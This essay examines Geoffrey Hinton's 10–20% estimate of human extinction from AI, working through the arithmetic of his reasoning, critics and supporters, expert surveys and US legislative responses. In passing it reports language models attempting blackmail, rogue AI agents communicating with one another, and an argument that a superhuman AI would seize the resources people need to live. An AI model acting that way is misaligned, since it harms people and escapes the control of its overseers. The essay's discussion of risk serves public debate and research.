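Someone who gives each of the four steps a 60% chance gets 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%, which is inside Hinton's range. At 40% a step the result is about 3%, and at 80% it is about 41%. People who chose these three figures could all accept every argument Hinton makes and differ only in how strongly they believe each step, and his examples don't show which figure is right. Adding disasters from misuse would raise all three totals by an amount that is just as hard to estimate.

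The total also depends on what people do about the danger. Hinton told CBS that a takeover was more likely if the world kept treating AI as a way to make profits, so his figure must include a guess about politics. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to single estimates for this reason. One person may give a high number because they think nobody can prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think people could prevent it but won't. A government deciding whether to pass strict safety rules would learn more from two estimates, one with the rules and one without.

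Hinton's arguments make it hard to defend a probability close to zero. Anyone who puts the risk at one in a million has to be almost certain that at least one of the four steps will fail, and should be able to say which. Hinton took roughly this position on *Newsnight* when he rejected 1%, though a careful sceptic could still reach 1% by giving each step a probability of about 32%.

### What the horizon does to the yearly risk

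Converting a probability to a yearly risk makes estimates with different horizons easier to compare. Let *p* be the probability of extinction over *T* years and *h* the risk in each year, supposing that *h* never changes. The chance of surviving all *T* years is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *T* times, and it must equal 1 − *p*. Solving for the yearly risk gives:

*h* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)

| Estimate | Yearly risk |
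|---|---|
| 10% over 30 years | 0.35% |
| 20% over 30 years | 0.74% |
| 20% over 20 years | 1.11% |
| 10% over 10 years | 1.05% |

The first two rows use the horizon that reporters attached to the *Today* answer. The third is the estimate Hinton accepted from Thompson, and the last is what his *Newsnight* answer would mean over ten years. The 10% figure appeared in both December 2024 and September 2026, but with those horizons the yearly risk tripled. If it stayed at 1.05% for 30 years, the total would be 27%, well above the range Hinton usually gives.

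A constant yearly risk is a rather bad simplification for this danger. Most of what Hinton fears requires superhuman AI, so the risk should be low until that AI arrives and might rise sharply afterwards. It could fall again if people learned to live with such AI safely.

This may explain how he could shorten his timeline without raising his extinction estimate. If he thinks of the 10–20% as the chance of extinction once superhuman AI arrives, an earlier arrival doesn't by itself change the figure, though having less time to prepare should raise it somewhat.

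A ten-year limit would require much stronger assumptions. Suppose there is an even chance that superhuman AI arrives by 2036. Leaving misuse aside, a 10% chance of extinction by then would require a 20% chance that superhuman AI, if it arrives by 2036, kills everyone by that date. If it arrived in 2034, it would have only two years to do so.

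## How scientists, executives, forecasters and politicians responded

### "Not grounded on science"

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips run much of the world's AI, bluntly rejected Hinton's extinction estimate. In July 2026 he called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" in an Axios interview, *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). Hong's *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026) reports that in September Huang told CBS there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030.

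A few days later, the podcaster Ezra Klein asked Huang about Hinton's 10% estimate. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reported that Huang said the figure had no basis in science or research, and that he would tell Hinton "it's irresponsible to say all that". He added that a prediction doesn't become scientific just because a scientist makes it. Scribner also reported that Huang worried such talk could scare young people away from college by convincing them there will be no jobs.

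Hinton answered in the Guardian on 13 October with his comparison to a bus that has a 10% chance of crashing, which he meant as a warning, not a prediction. Constantin also reported Hinton's point that rogue AI agents now communicate with one another, which people had called science fiction only a few years before.

Hinton and Huang disagree less about the number than the exchange suggests, since Hinton himself has called such estimates wild guesses. They differ over how to respond when nobody can calculate a risk, which Hinton thinks is a reason for caution and Huang thinks is a reason to say nothing. The bus comparison gives Hinton's case only limited support, because a passenger loses little by waiting for the next bus, while a society that holds back AI may give up new medicines and higher incomes. It will mainly persuade people who think those benefits can wait or that there is a safer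 way to get them.

Huang's 0% estimate also covers a much shorter period than Hinton's 10–20%, to which reporters usually attach a 30-year horizon. Spread evenly over 30 years, Hinton's estimate implies a risk of about 1.4–2.9% in the next four years. The risk in those years would be lower if most of the danger comes only after superhuman AI arrives. Huang and Hinton are therefore much closer on the risk by 2030 than the difference between 0% and 10% suggests.

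Even so, zero is a strong claim. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) points out that the AI companies don't use that figure, and that Huang's previous position was narrower. He had said that apocalyptic predictions lacked a scientific basis, which is a criticism of the evidence, and that companies should slow down if they felt out of control. He told Klein that if labs can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". Someone can believe that AI might do serious damage and still rule out extinction by 2030, but Huang offers no calculation to support doing so.

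The best support for a very low estimate is that every past prediction of the end of the world has failed, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one. A small probability for the next four years is easy to defend, but a probability of exactly zero has no more scientific basis than Hinton's 10%.

### Whether governments should use such numbers

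Two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made a more careful version of Huang's complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They considered three possible sources of a trustworthy probability: past cases, a well-tested theory and forecasters' judgement. No past case resembles extinction by AI, and nobody has a well-tested theory of AI and society like the physics that lets astronomers work out an asteroid's path. That leaves forecasters' judgement, which is only as reliable as their track record.

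Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a good record on elections or wars is little evidence of skill at judging very unlikely disasters. The usual scoring methods barely penalize mistakes about them. A common one squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to something that never happens loses only 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001 points, even if the true risk was one in a million and the forecast was 10,000 times too high.

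They concluded that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on these numbers, because a government that restricts people owes them reasons they can examine. They preferred policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

The best reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk. A government that leaves AI alone is assuming that the danger is small enough to accept, whether or not anyone writes down a percentage. A few months earlier, the blogger Scott Alexander defended such numbers in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argued that replacing them with words like "unlikely" only makes it harder to tell what the speaker believes, since "unlikely" could mean 20% or one in a million.

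Alexander's argument is a good reason for Hinton to say "10–20%" when somebody asks how worried he is, but the figure still isn't a measurement that a regulator could use in a cost-benefit analysis. This hardly matters for some policies. Hinton's proposal to make companies show a product is safe before selling it could be worthwhile whether the risk is 2% or 20%. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would cost far more, and the difference between those figures could decide whether it was worthwhile.

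### The radiologists

Huang told Klein that all of Hinton's predictions "have been wrong" and gave radiology as his example. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Hospitals did start using AI to read scans, but they kept hiring radiologists. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025, New York Times) reported that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016. Besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans.

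Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Digital Watch reported his admission that he was off by about a factor of three, which would move his date for AI to outperform radiologists from 2021 to 2031.

Huang said on Lex Fridman's podcast that computer vision was "completely superhuman" and that every radiology platform now relied on AI, yet the number of radiologists had grown. In his view, Hinton was right about the technology but wrong to conclude that hospitals would need fewer people. That mistake was serious because radiologists take years to train, and a country that had followed Hinton's advice in 2016 would now be badly short of them.

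The miss is most relevant to his timeline estimate, which is also a forecast of when AI will outperform people. If he is out by a factor of three again, "ten years" from 2026 becomes 30, which puts superhuman AI in 2056 and is within the 30–50 year range he abandoned in 2023. But one error is a poor basis for a correction factor, and he has also erred in the other direction, since by 2025 he thought AI had developed faster than he expected. Huang's "all" is also too sweeping, because Hinton spent decades betting on neural networks when most of his field thought they would fail.

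Hinton's radiology prediction is less informative about his extinction estimate, which depends on what goals AI systems would have and whether people could stop them. It does show that he can be very sure of something and wrong, which is a good reason to discount his confidence, although he expresses far less confidence in the 10–20% estimate than he did in the radiology prediction.

### Overstated, or a distraction

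Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, thinks today's language models are a long way from human intelligence because they don't understand the physical world. When the Wall Street Journal asked him whether AI would soon threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S." (Mims, 2024, *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat*). He also argues that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate, and that engineers can build guardrails into an AI's goals.

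According to Digital Watch's summary of the 2025 summit, Hinton replied that language models were already behaving in worrying ways, such as attempting blackmail. His argument about subgoals also doesn't require AI to enjoy power. LeCun's guardrails would address this problem if they worked, so his optimism is largely a prediction that engineers will get them right before the systems become dangerous.

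Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, is another long-standing sceptic. In 2015 he compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were promoting the fear of extinction to win regulation that would hurt their open-source competitors. Hinton replied on Twitter that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. CBS News interviewed both Hinton and Ng for *AI risks* (2026), a television report from late September, and asked Ng whether people should take the latest warnings seriously.

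That is a fair defence of Hinton, though not of executives who still run AI companies. Huang made a similar accusation in 2026, saying that people who build AI and predict disaster "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". But Hong noted that Nvidia is one of the AI industry's most important suppliers, so its chief executive has a commercial interest too. Suspicion about motives is a reason to check people's arguments more carefully, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

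Others object that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, said in 2023 that Hinton was "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography to worry about something further off (O'Brien 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). She was also upset that he had stayed quiet at Google after the company forced out Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of language models. Even if she is right about his conduct, that doesn't make his extinction estimate less accurate.

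Aidan Gomez, whose company, Cohere, has Hinton as an investor, told O'Brien that fearmongering about the models of 2023 getting hold of nuclear weapons was harmful to "real pragmatic policy efforts". That is not the danger Hinton describes.

Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Ontario, raised the same concern in September 2026 about the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years, which Hinton had declined to call unreasonable. Daley thought the figure was "thrown out for effect" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *‘Really scary’*). He was less worried about extinction than about harms people already feel, but like Hinton, he wanted governments to think seriously about regulation.

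Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction warnings crowd out other concerns in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it but not less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. Legislators might react differently, because they have limited time and have to choose which bills to work on.

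### Those who share his fear

Some researchers think Hinton's estimate of 10–20% is too low. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training gives an AI goals nobody chose, and that a superhuman AI could pursue nearly any such goal better by taking the resources people need to live. They therefore consider extinction the default outcome. Hinton accepts much of this reasoning but thinks people might still find a way to make AI care about them.

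Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, told the Associated Press in May 2023 that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns. He said the main difference was that Hinton was "kind of a pessimistic person", while he was more of an optimist. A few months later, he told Australia's ABC that the probability of a catastrophic outcome was around 20%, the top of the range Hinton would later use.

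Bengio has since put less weight on the exact figure. He told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. In October 2026 he, Hinton and hundreds of other scientists signed a letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. Constantin reported that the body would also record containment failures. Those records could eventually give forecasters some of the data they lack.

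### How his figure compares with surveys and tournaments

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers. In late 2023 the team surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15% of those contacted took part.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 experts on various risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, exchanged arguments for several months (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023). The table gives the median for each study, which is the middle answer when all the answers are in order.

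| Who answered | Event | Horizon | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people can't control advanced AI | None | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
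| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2.1% |

Hinton's estimate of 10–20% is above most of these medians, and its lower end is about 26 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction. But the mean answers to the survey's three questions were between 14% and 20%, because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. It is therefore accurate to say either that Hinton's estimate is two to four times the typical researcher's or that it is about the same as the researchers' mean.

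The questions also differ from the one Hinton answers. The survey counted permanent disempowerment along with extinction, so its figures for extinction alone would probably be lower. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, and its forecasts covered almost 80 years, whereas Hinton usually gives no time period.

Small changes in wording had large effects. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the true probability for the second question in the table can't be higher than for the first. Yet its median answer was twice as high. The effect was even larger for timelines. The survey's combined forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't reach even odds that they could do every occupation until 2116, which is hard to reconcile with the first date.

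Both studies are also old for a fast-moving subject. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a 2025 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters had put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI experts had put it at 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Participants who expected such slow progress may also have underestimated the risk of extinction, though we can't tell from this error by how much.

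The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has more than 300 members and began publishing results in November 2025. In the first results, the experts on average gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. That is fairly close to superhuman AI, so Hinton's "ten years or less" is not an eccentric view. These results covered progress and social effects but not extinction, so they don't show whether other experts share his 10–20% estimate of that risk.

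### What politicians did with the warnings

Interviewers, including the former minister Sajid Javid on *Today*, have done most to spread Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will cause human extinction. Legislators have mostly turned to Hinton as a witness to the danger, and their use of his numbers is harder to trace.

Hinton's most prominent appearance before politicians was on 16 September 2026, when he addressed a private briefing for senators of both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders had called it to discuss AI's "extraordinary dangers" (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). The other scheduled speakers were the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Hinton gave reporters his one-year deadline for Congress afterwards.

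A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Sanders was already alarmed when he invited Hinton, so the bill's timing does not show that Hinton prompted it. Other lawmakers had also begun calling for new rules before the briefing. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) linked their calls to the warnings from two Anthropic researchers.

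The alarm didn't quickly produce a federal law. Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September, and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the November election. AI bills were still in committee in December, Newsweek reported in *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

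In 2024 Hinton also backed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then supported New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes. Both bills had many other supporters and powerful opponents, so it is unclear from the outcomes how much his endorsement mattered, and even less clear how much his estimates did.
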